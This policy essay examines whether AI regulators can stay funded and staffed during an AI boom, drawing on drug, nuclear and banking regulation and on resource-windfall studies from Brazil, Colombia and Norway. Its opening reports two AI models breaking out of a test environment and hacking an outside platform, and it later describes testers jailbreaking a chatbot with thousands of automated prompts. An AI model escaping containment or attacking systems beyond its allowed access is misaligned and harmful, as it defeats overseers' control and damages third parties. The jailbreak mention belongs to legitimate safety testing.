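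The EU still depends on companies to learn what has gone wrong. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). National authorities, which enforce other parts of the law, were further behind. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, though the deadline was the previous August.

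Eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to expand its AI Act enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The team would grow by about 45% a year, faster than even an industry growing by 30% a year. A government starting with such a small team could therefore keep up for a few years at very little cost.

Regulators often start small. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalls that the country's factory inspectorate started in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The inspectorate had decades to develop, but under explosive growth an AI regulator might have only a few years.

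A reorganisation can also cause delays that extra funding can't make up. In July 2026 Britain's new government disbanded DSIT, AISI's parent department, and moved its work elsewhere. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes about a year, or what he called three generations of advanced AI models, Computer Weekly reported.

### Could the industry pay for its own oversight?

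A government could make its AI regulator less dependent on the yearly budget by charging fees to the companies it regulates. American drug and nuclear regulators have charged such fees for decades.

Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on Congress for the money to review new medicines, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then allowed the agency to charge for applications, and it used the money to hire more reviewers. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The fee for an application that requires clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

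The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on industry. It charges around $5 million a year for each working reactor and bills by the hour for work on individual licences. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so it can cut the agency's budget even though taxpayers pay little of it.

Neither system would keep pace with an AI boom automatically. A fee per model would bring in nothing extra if a company sold ten times as much access to the same model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a more suitable system. It charges each bank according to its assets, so its income grows as the banks do. Van Nieuwerburgh projects roughly $1 trillion of AI investment a year. A 0.01% levy on that would raise about $100 million, about nine times CAISI's present budget, and the revenue would rise with the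 industry.

Critics argue that fees make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug companies every five years, before Congress renews the fees, and the goals include deadlines for reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Safety problems later forced drugs in the first group off the market several times as often. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain. The deadlines, rather than the fees themselves, seem to have put pressure on reviewers, but companies had agreed to pay the fees in return for the deadlines.

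Relying on fees is more dangerous for a regulator when a few companies pay most of them. Washington Mutual, the largest bank under the Office of Thrift Supervision, provided up to 15% of the office's fee income before it failed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years, but that the office had done little to make the bank fix them. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of charter, and take their fees with them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so each would provide much more than 15% of an AI regulator's fee income. Legislators could reduce the risk by writing the fee formula into law, so that no company could bargain over its fee or avoid it by choosing another regulator.

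A regulator funded by annual appropriations depends on industry in a different way, because companies can lobby the legislators who vote on its budget. Whether they would lobby for a larger or smaller budget depends on how a slow regulator affects them. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so delays cost it money, which is why the industry accepted fees in 1992. British law doesn't require approval for AI models, so a slow regulator there costs an AI company almost nothing. If companies had to get approval before releasing a model, they would have a strong reason to want the regulator well staffed, but they would also press it to approve models quickly, as drug companies did.

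### Why booms draw staff away

Even a generous budget may not buy enough expertise, because a boom gives a regulator's staff better offers elsewhere.

Some of the best evidence comes from banking. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used public CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. Agencies' net staff gains were smaller when banking was doing well, mainly because more people left for private jobs. Over time, staff also stayed for shorter periods, especially the better educated.

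The study casts doubt on the idea that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. More regulators left for jobs in the industry when enforcement was intense, and more people joined the regulators too. A likely explanation is that strict rules make people who understand them more valuable. This eases concerns about regulators' honesty, but not about whether they would have enough staff. Bank regulators could at least rebuild their staff during downturns. An AI regulator would not get that chance if an AI boom lasted ten years without a slump.

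Philippon and Reshef (2012) suggested in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* that regulators failed to keep up with the finance industry partly because they couldn't match its pay. They found that in 1990 finance workers earned about the same as other workers with similar education. By 2006 they earned 50% more, and top finance executives earned 250% more than executives elsewhere.

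Something similar happened during the American shale boom. In fiscal 2012, more than 20% of the petroleum engineers at the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, left their jobs, compared with an average of 9.1% across the federal government. In two 2014 reports, both titled *Oil and Gas*, the GAO blamed higher industry salaries and slow government hiring. It also found that the bureau had failed to inspect 57% of the wells drilled between 2009 and 2012 that it considered high priority. Outdated guidance and incomplete data also contributed, so better pay alone would not have solved the bureau's problems. Congress let the Interior Department pay some of its oil and gas specialists up to 25% more, which narrowed the pay gap with the industry.

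An extra 25% would make little difference in AI. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who turned down $2 million took a pay cut of about 90%. The British government offered up to £174,000 for the official in charge of all its AI policy (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The American government's general pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, the Wall Street Journal reported that December.

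Company shares make the pay gap especially hard for governments to close during a boom. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped to found AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined, a choice he described as "expensive". Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and at nearly $900 billion by May 2026. An early stake would have grown less than 225-fold, because later investors took part of the company. Government salaries still can't compete with such gains, and explosive growth could make them common.

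Governments can at least hire faster. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying. At AISI's request, the commission let it hire for certain roles without the usual open competition, if candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission has since extended the arrangement to other organisations. But this did not change pay, and under the rules such exceptions are meant for fixed-term needs. AISI recently advertised for someone to manage pay and retention, which suggests that keeping staff remains a concern.

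AISI's success in hiring shows that some people will take a large pay cut to do work they think is important. Staff there sometimes describe the job as a "tour of duty". A boom might make such hiring easier, since more people would have already made a fortune and could afford to work for the government.

People who move between AI companies and government can bring conflicts of interest. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, science committee chair Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's new role at Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. A government could require a long gap between public and private jobs, but longer gaps would make hiring harder because recruits would have to give up more income.

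### Could AI do the work instead?

The best reply to the argument that regulators will fall behind is that if AI can replace experts in the rest of the economy, it should be able to replace some of them in government too. An AI system won't leave for a better-paid job, and if the price of its work falls quickly, a budget that grows by 3% a year could buy much more analysis each year.

AISI already automates part of its testing. The Star describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, so other governments and researchers don't have to build their own.

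Studies of more traditional inspectors suggest that AI could, in theory, make them much more effective. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined a programme in which the American workplace safety agency chose some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. They then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and found that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many with the same number of inspections.

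Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, did a similar exercise for water pollution. Sending inspectors to the facilities most likely to fail would have uncovered about seven times as many violations. But the improvement shrank to twofold when they added constraints like those real agencies face, requiring every facility to have some chance of inspection and each state to stay within its own inspection budget.

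Both results come from simulations, and a trial in an Indian state was less encouraging. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms*, trained a model on tax returns to find fake companies set up to evade tax. Inspectors visited the addresses and confirmed that the model was accurate. But the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fake companies deregistered or the amount of tax recovered. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, note that the tax department had no clear procedure for tracking or acting on the model's warnings.

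The American Treasury had more success with fraudulent cheques. It said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in fiscal 2024. The Treasury issues the cheques itself, so it could probably act on a warning more easily than the Indian officials could. An AI regulator would be closer to the Indian case if it had to persuade a minister, a court or a company before anything happened.

General-purpose AI tools have had modest effects on civil servants so far. In a British survey, 57% of DSIT's staff said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour is less than 3% of a working week, and these are the staff's own estimates. Newer systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves should save much more, though how much will depend on the parts of the job that still need a person.

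One such part is the decision itself. American courts can overturn an agency's ruling if the agency can't give adequate reasons for it, and the British committee insists that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Michigan's experience shows why such rules make sense. Between 2013 and 2015 the state used a computer system to accuse people claiming unemployment benefit of fraud, often without any human review. When it later reviewed about 22,000 of these accusations, it found that 93% were wrong.

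Human review limits how many more cases an agency can handle with AI, but the limit may be high. Suppose a case takes an official ten days, including one day to check the evidence and make the decision. If AI did the rest instantly, the official could handle ten times as many cases. That would offset about ten years in which the workload grew by 30% a year and the budget by 3%. After that, the agency would need many more officials, or permission to let AI make some of the decisions.

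But AI can't analyse information that a regulator doesn't have, so the regulator would still need to see companies' internal records. Companies could give regulators continuous access to test results and incident logs, which AI could read far faster than people can. The AI Office can already demand much of this material, but AISI would need a new law to demand it. Bullock and colleagues warn that, taken too far, the same abilities could help a government watch and control its citizens.

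Regulators would also need AI, and the best systems belong to the companies they oversee. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will look for biological threats and won't regulate either company, so the conflict of interest is indirect. But a regulator with the same arrangement could lose its tools if it angered its supplier. It might also miss a model's faults if it used that same model to check for them. A government could pay full price, use several suppliers or run models on its own computers, though these options would cost more or mean using weaker systems.

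Companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. If companies' private models were far ahead of the ones regulators could use, regulators would be checking the work of more capable systems with less capable ones.

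Companies can also use AI against a regulator in more ordinary ways. They could search a rule for loopholes before it took effect, contest every fine, or answer a simple request with thousands of pages. The regulator could use AI to read the pages, but its officials would still have to respond to the serious arguments in them. The side that has to prove its case would have more of this work to do. If the law made a company show that its model was safe, the company would pay for most of the testing, and the regulator, with its smaller budget, would only have to pay for checking the results.

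## Have resource windfalls made governments more capable?

A windfall is a large, sudden gain in revenue that a government did not work to raise, most often from finding oil or minerals. Windfalls are the nearest precedent for the revenue an AI boom could bring, and they have made governments richer much more reliably than more capable. Some Brazilian towns that received extra money taught more children to read. Others reported large increases in spending that did little for their residents, and in several places corruption rose or officials collected less tax.

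The pessimistic reading of this record, known as the resource curse, is that income from oil or minerals weakens institutions, accountability or growth. Researchers still dispute it, especially for whole countries. The clearest evidence comes from Brazil and Colombia, where researchers can compare similar towns that received different amounts of money for reasons the towns did not control.

### How money could weaken a government

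A government that depends on taxes has to find out what people earn and own, and give them a reason to pay. Taxpayers in turn have a reason to watch what happens to their money. A government funded by oil can skip much of this work. It needs fewer tax inspectors and land surveyors, and citizens who pay no taxes may not notice how much money it has. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state because its government relies on rent from a resource.

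Another mechanism works even if voters know exactly how large the budget is. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) models a mayor who divides a budget between public services and private gain. Voters see the services but not the theft, and they judge the mayor's competence by how much the budget provides. Suppose an honest mayor turns a budget of 100 into services worth 100. A mayor who steals 10 provides 90 and looks 10% less competent. If the budget doubles to 200, a mayor who steals 10 provides 190 and looks only 5% less competent. Stealing 20 now damages the mayor's reputation no more than stealing 10 did before.

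The extra money also changes who runs for office. Able people tend to have good careers to lose if an auditor catches them stealing, so the chance to steal attracts them less than it attracts other candidates. The mayor then faces weaker opponents and can steal with even less risk.

A windfall can also start a fight over who gets it. If ten regions share a fund equally, a region that obtains an extra 100 for itself keeps the whole benefit but bears only 10 of the cost. Every region therefore demands more than it would if it bore the full cost, and subsidies and favours use up the fund. In the worst cases, armed groups fight over the money. An AI regulator would do badly even in a peaceful fight, because it has few people to press its claims.

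### What Brazilian towns did with the money

Brazil's federal government shares tax revenue with municipalities by a formula based on population. These transfers provide about 40% of a small municipality's revenue. The payment jumps at fixed population thresholds, the lowest in this study being 10,189, so a town of 10,200 people should receive more than a town of 10,150, though the two are probably otherwise similar. Comparing towns just above and below a threshold, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore approximates an experiment that gives out money at random.

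Since 2003 the federal government has also chosen municipalities by lottery and audited their books. Brollo and colleagues combined data from the two schemes for 1,202 audited municipalities. A 10% increase in transfers raised the share where auditors found some irregularity by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 79%. It raised the share with serious violations, such as rigged contracts or inflated invoices, by 7.3 points, from an average of 46%. The share of sitting mayors' challengers who had a degree fell by 2.7 points, and the mayors' chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

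Most of the projects the auditors examined used other federal money, not the transfers that jump at the thresholds, so it is less likely that they found more corruption only because richer towns sign more contracts. The share of audited money involved in serious violations rose too, by about 0.9 percentage points from an average of 2.1%. Voters also punished mayors less for exposed corruption in towns just above a threshold, as the model predicts.

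These estimates describe small changes in revenue and can't be extrapolated far. If every extra 10% of revenue raised the share of Brazilian towns with an irregularity by 4.7 percentage points, a 45% increase would mean that every town had one. A government whose revenue kept pace with 30% annual economic growth would exceed that increase in its second year.

The results for oil royalties are worse. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. The rigs are far offshore, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, brings in its workers and equipment from elsewhere, so the oil did little for the local economy except provide royalties to local governments. The two groups of areas were similar in 1970, before nearly all the discoveries, after adjusting for geography.

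The town halls reported spending about 18 cents of each extra real (Brazil's currency) on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport and 10 on health. Yet water and sewage connections did not measurably improve, and areas with more oil revenue had, if anything, fewer paved roads. After five years, the number of teachers and classrooms had risen slightly, but that gain disappeared when Caselli and Michaels compared changes over time instead of levels. Average household income did not rise detectably. The poorest fifth of households gained around ten cents for each extra real per person, whereas dividing the money equally would have given everyone a full real.

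Caselli and Michaels suspect embezzlement. In 2008 investigators accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer in 2000, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Residents may not have known how much oil money the town received, since two-thirds of respondents to a local survey in 2004 underestimated its monthly oil income. The evidence of theft is circumstantial. The statistical precision also depends heavily on two areas with very high output, although the main conclusions hold when areas with onshore oil are added to the sample.

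Some of the money may have bought political support without anyone stealing it. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2010) found that royalties greatly increased the number of municipal employees without significantly improving education or the supply of health care. The royalties also gave sitting mayors a large advantage in the next election.

But extra money has sometimes improved education and reduced poverty. *Financing Local Development* (Litschig 2012) studied the same kind of population thresholds two decades earlier. Municipalities just above a threshold spent about 20% more per person between 1982 and 1985 than those just below. By 1991, people who had been of school age at the time had about 0.3 more years of schooling, an increase of 7%. Literacy was about 4 percentage points higher than in comparison towns, where it was 76%, and poverty was about 4 points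 lower than their rate of 64%. Litschig estimates that each additional year of schooling cost about $126, including whatever officials stole or wasted, which was close to the Brazilian average.

This doesn't contradict the corruption study. If serious violations involve about 2% of the money, a town can have a corrupt mayor and still build schools. The towns' poverty is a likelier explanation for the good result than pressure from voters. They were so poor that they had obvious uses for more money, and the schooling gains were largest in the less developed north. Voter pressure can't fully explain the result because Brazilians who could not read, about 40% of the population, could not vote until 1985. The EU's small AI evaluation unit is in a similar position to these towns, so the first few million euros would probably help it more than the hundredth million.

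A forecast windfall that never arrives can also harm governments. Katovich (2022) followed 48 Brazilian municipalities affected by announcements of offshore discoveries. By 2017, only 18 of them had received at least half of the forecast revenue. Katovich estimates that after ten years, disappointment had reduced revenue per person by 27% and spending on public goods by 26%.

### Taxes and royalties in Colombia

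The Brazilian studies don't show whether oil money is worse than other money or whether weak governments waste whatever they get. Martínez (2016) answered this in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* by comparing two kinds of revenue in Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. Property tax revenue rises by about a quarter when the national geography institute revalues a town's land and buildings, on a schedule the town barely controls. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price, which Colombia is too small to influence.

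An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax raised school enrolment by 1.4% and an index of water quality by 14%. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect, and Martínez estimates that the effects of tax revenue were at least ten times as large. Property tax also improved services in towns that received oil money, so incompetent officials alone do not explain why royalties achieved so little. Extra royalties did make a national watchdog more likely to prosecute mayors, find them guilty and remove them from office.

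The law already required towns to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets. Officials nominally complied, but the services did not improve. A law that reserved AI revenue for AI oversight might therefore achieve less than its supporters hoped.

It is less clear why the two kinds of money had such different effects. Colombian mayors cannot run for re-election, so the fear of losing office, which is central to the Brazilian model, can't directly explain the gap. Martínez suggests that people who pay a tax either know more about the money or care more about it. Consistent with this, higher property tax made protests about local services more likely and higher royalties made them less likely, but the difference was not statistically significant.

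*The natural resource curse*, by Ayala-García and Dall'erba, reached a similar conclusion about services. It found that royalties made municipalities less efficient at turning spending into education and health care between 2003 and 2011.

In 2012 Colombia changed its royalty formula to send less to the places that produced oil and coal and more to the rest of the country, especially poor areas. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter, 2025) uses the new formula to estimate how 1,095 municipalities adjusted their own taxes. On average, each extra peso of royalties reduced local tax revenue by 82 cents. In poor municipalities without oil, gas or coal, which gained most from the reform, the reduction was about 1.05 pesos, so their total income did not rise. Municipalities that lost royalties made up about 78 cents of each lost peso by collecting more tax.

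That contrast between winners and losers is weaker than it sounds, because the gap between the two estimates is about the size of its margin of error and many of the supposed losers received more royalties after the reform. In municipalities without oil, gas or coal, tax revenue rose from about 97,000 pesos per person before the reform to 179,000 afterwards, adjusted for inflation. The finding is that it would have risen further without the royalties.

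*The Effectiveness of Natural Resources Funds* (Ome, Giles Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of royalties on tax revenue between 2000 and 2010. The difference may be due to what towns expected. A mayor has reason to keep the tax office working during an oil boom that could end next year, but less reason after a change in the law promises the money indefinitely. If so, an AI windfall that was expected to last would do more damage to a government's ability to tax than one that looked temporary.

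Ome and colleagues focused on a national savings fund that made some municipalities set aside part of their oil revenue in good months and let them withdraw it in bad ones. A 1% increase in royalties raised spending on buildings and equipment by 0.2%, but membership of the fund cancelled that effect. Membership made no difference to running costs or other kinds of investment. A similar fund could give an AI regulator a steadier budget through booms and slumps, though it would not make the regulator spend the money well.

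To get money under the new royalty system, towns also had to propose projects and have them approved by a committee of national, regional and local government members, and a new national system monitored the work. Gallego, Maldonado and Trujillo (2018), in *Blessing a Curse?*, found that royalties did more for household incomes, health, education and water supply after the change than before. They estimate that monthly income rose by 130,000 pesos for every additional 100,000 pesos of royalties per person, which is hard to accept as the effect of the money alone. They attribute the larger benefits after the reform to better local administration more than to competition for funds or closer scrutiny, but the reform changed all three at once.

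So one reform may have made towns better at spending money but worse at collecting it. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023) adds that the damage to tax collection varied. Across 1,078 Colombian municipalities, those that produced oil or minerals made more effort to tax when their administrations were more efficient.

### The dispute over whole countries

The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known modern case for a resource curse on whole countries. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that heavy oil exporters were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. He argued that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for security forces.

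Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparisons between countries mix up the effect of oil with everything else that differs between them. For example, bad government may cause dependence on oil by preventing other industries from developing. When they followed individual countries over much longer periods, they found no general tendency for governments to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their estimates suggested that governments became less so.

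Jørgen Andersen and Ross then re-examined the same data and found a resource curse that appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, oil does little political harm until the government receives most of the profits.

*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), by Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik, offers an explanation for why resource windfalls help some countries and hurt others. In their model, people with business talent can either produce things or compete for a share of the resource income. Where laws are weak and officials corrupt, competing for a share pays better than producing, so the resource draws talent away from the rest of the economy and slows growth. If institutions are sound, people gain little by competing for a share, and the resource adds to national income.

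Tania Masi, Antonio Savoia and Kunal Sen found a similar pattern for fiscal capacity, a government's ability to raise revenue from its economy. Resource income harms fiscal capacity less in countries where other institutions limit the power of the president or prime minister.

Benjamin Smith and David Waldner are more sceptical, arguing in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) that researchers have mistaken the effects of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide law. The town studies avoid many of these problems because every town in a study has the same constitution and national government. But a Brazilian mayor can't rewrite election law or command an army, so we can learn little from these studies about the most serious harms that Ross had in mind.

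### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the argument to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments pay for schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, governments would get their revenue from AI companies and would lose that reason to invest in people. Citizens without jobs would also have less bargaining power, because nobody would need their work.

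Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people as soldiers, officials and engineers, and AI could replace these workers too.

They propose using corporate taxes' share of government revenue as a warning sign of the resource curse in rich countries. That share was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022, while resources provide about a third of revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise toward those levels would be a sign of the curse. In the United States the share fell in 2026, because corporate tax receipts fell while receipts from individuals rose. Explosive growth could quickly reverse that. In the imaginary economy whose wages stayed at 60 while output grew by 30% a year, taxes on capital would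 rise from 29% of revenue to 93% in ten years.

But a high share does not determine how a government behaves. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and is among the best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine also discuss research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which leads rulers to buy off the population with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone in an autocracy with advanced AI, since the ruler could detect plots early and put down uprisings with autonomous weapons.

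The theory is less convincing for democracies. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet the American government spends heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. A government funded by AI companies would still have to win elections. Drago and Laine accept that votes give citizens power, and they think escaping the curse probably requires democracy. But votes might not keep their power for long if citizens had nothing else to bargain with.

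Timing is another weakness. An incentive to neglect schools would take years to have much effect, while a small group using AI might seize power or flood a country with propaganda within months. A defender of the theory could reply that such a group would succeed more easily once the state no longer needed many people's cooperation. The argument also assumes that AI replaces nearly all workers. If some essential tasks still needed humans and kept them in well-paid work, governments would still have a reason to educate the next generation.

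Even if the theory is right, it is about investment in people, not regulation of AI. A ruler who neglected hospitals might still inspect AI companies closely, because they would be the main source of revenue and a possible threat to the ruler's power. Such inspections could make the state safer without protecting the public.

### How far does AI resemble oil?

The most encouraging difference between AI and natural resources is who owns them. Colombia's oil and minerals belong to the public, and companies pay for the right to extract them. Petrobras belongs largely to the Brazilian state. Private companies own the leading AI models and most of the data centres, so a government has to tax their profits rather than simply collect the proceeds. Taxing a multinational company requires auditors, accounting rules and information about the business, some of which would also help an AI regulator.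 If Andersen and Ross are right that the resource curse began when governments took over the profits, private ownership should weaken it, unless governments nationalise AI companies or buy large stakes in them.

AI companies can shift profits and new data centres abroad, but Petrobras could not move an oilfield to avoid a royalty. Governments would find it harder to collect an AI windfall than an oil windfall. That reduces the risk of governments becoming so rich that they can ignore their citizens, but it also lets AI companies threaten to move business abroad, a threat that oil companies lacked. Studies of oil towns can't show how officials would respond to that threat.

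Martínez's comparison suggests that it matters who feels a tax. To most voters, a profits tax on five AI companies would resemble a royalty, since they would neither pay it directly nor have much idea how large it was. Most voters would feel the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend, which would probably make it less popular but might also lead them to watch more closely how the government used the revenue. This advantage is speculative, because Colombian homeowners paying a property tax bill may react quite differently from customers paying a few cents more for an AI service.

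Most of the countries where AI companies now operate also had strong institutions before the boom. The United States and the members of the European Union have established tax agencies, courts and audit offices, whereas the Brazilian municipalities in these studies raised only about 6% of their revenue from local taxes, and many had little experience of managing large projects. The evidence from Mehlum and colleagues and from Masi and colleagues therefore implies a smaller risk for the United States and the EU members. But those findings come from windfalls in economies growing at ordinary rates, and no country has had to absorb revenue that rose tenfold in a decade because machines had taken over most of its work.

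None of these studies measures regulation, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They measure corrupt contracts, tax receipts, teachers, classrooms and water quality. The Brazilian towns did not regulate the company that made them rich, because that was a national agency's job. A town that wasted its royalties is some evidence about whether money improves a public body, but not about whether the money made officials more reluctant to inspect a rig.

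National oversight of the towns did work in these studies. Federal auditors uncovered the irregularities in Brazil, and a national watchdog removed the mayors in Colombia. Both answered to a government other than the one that received the windfall, so a mayor with more money could not easily cut their budgets or replace their staff. A national government enriched by AI would have no such authority above it. The country's own courts, legislature, audit office and press would have to oversee it, and all but the press would depend on its treasury.

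## What happens when a government profits from the industry it regulates?

When a government earns money from an industry, regulating it strictly can reduce the government's income. Governments can limit this conflict by keeping the officials who enforce the rules independent of those who want the revenue. Norway separated the two before it earned most of its oil money, while the United States did so only after an oil disaster. Since 2025, the American government has acquired shares in a leading chip company through the same department that controls chip exports.

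Suppose a safety rule reduces an AI company's yearly profit by $1 billion. If the government taxes profits at 21%, it loses $210 million a year. If it also owns a tenth of the company, its share of the remaining profit falls by $79 million. But if investors value the company at 30 times its yearly profit after tax, the government's shares lose about $2.4 billion in value. Few voters would notice the lost tax, but newspapers would report the fall in the share price the same day.

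The rule may still be worth having, because an accident could cost the public far more than $1 billion a year. But the accident may never happen, and a finance ministry may give more weight to the revenue it receives every year.

Ownership can also help a government regulate. A public director on a company's board could learn about a dangerous model before its release, and a large shareholder could vote against releasing it. But David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that publicly owned American facilities broke federal clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to punish the public ones. Most of these owners were local governments running a utility or hospital, so a minority stake in an AI company might work differently.

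### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs. In fiscal 2008 it brought in about $23 billion from energy and minerals on land and at sea.

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. President Obama's commission of inquiry mainly blamed the companies. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and two of its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

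The commission also blamed the government. Its report said that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Former senator Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission, said this conflict of interest had led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The agency's funding had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation.

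These weaknesses affected the well. An MMS official took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's unusual plan for plugging it. The agency had no rules for the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the explosion. It had also been trying since the early 1990s to require companies to adopt systematic safety plans, but industry resistance had delayed the rule for years.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the revenue, since an agency with too few experts would have struggled even if it had collected nothing. But the revenue and the shortage of experts may be related. Most of the oil money went to the Treasury rather than the agency's budget, so politicians could welcome the income from drilling without paying for more inspectors. A government could similarly receive a fortune from AI companies and still run a poor AI regulator.

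In May 2010 the interior secretary moved revenue collection to a separate office. Graham and the other chairman, William Reilly, said this didn't go far enough, because leasing and safety still had the same boss. In 2011 the department put them in separate bureaus, but both still reported to the same assistant secretary. The commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, with a director who served a fixed term.

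In July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged the two bureaus again through an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The department argued that the merger would end duplicated work, that the safety rules adopted since the spill would remain, and that failures by companies had been the main cause of the disaster. Revenue collection stays separate, so the order does not fully restore the old arrangement.

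Critics fear that leasing will again take priority over safety. Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the government's response to the spill, said in E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that when the two are combined, the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm". The administration also proposed cutting the bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The department is right about who caused the spill, but inspectors are there to catch companies' mistakes.

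### What Norway did before the money came

Norway discovered Ekofisk, its first large oilfield, in 1969. In 1972, when the state had earned very little from oil, parliament divided responsibility for the industry among three bodies. A ministry set policy, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate regulated the companies, and a new state company, Statoil (now Equinor), looked for oil and produced it.

Norway already had a stable democracy and a professional civil service when the oil money arrived. It also had experience bargaining with foreign investors, because early in the twentieth century it had passed laws to control the companies buying its waterfalls for hydroelectric power. Its government was therefore already capable, unlike those of many of the Brazilian and Colombian towns that received windfalls.

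Parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996, 25 years after production began. The central bank manages the fund and invests it only abroad. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return over time, currently estimated at 3% a year after inflation. This makes public services less dependent on any one year's oil income, so a rule that slowed production would not force immediate spending cuts.

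Norway also did not separate safety from other kinds of regulation until 2004. Before then, the Directorate both managed oil resources and supervised safety, a combination the United States has just restored. But it reported to a different ministry for each job, so the minister who wanted more oil did not control the safety work.

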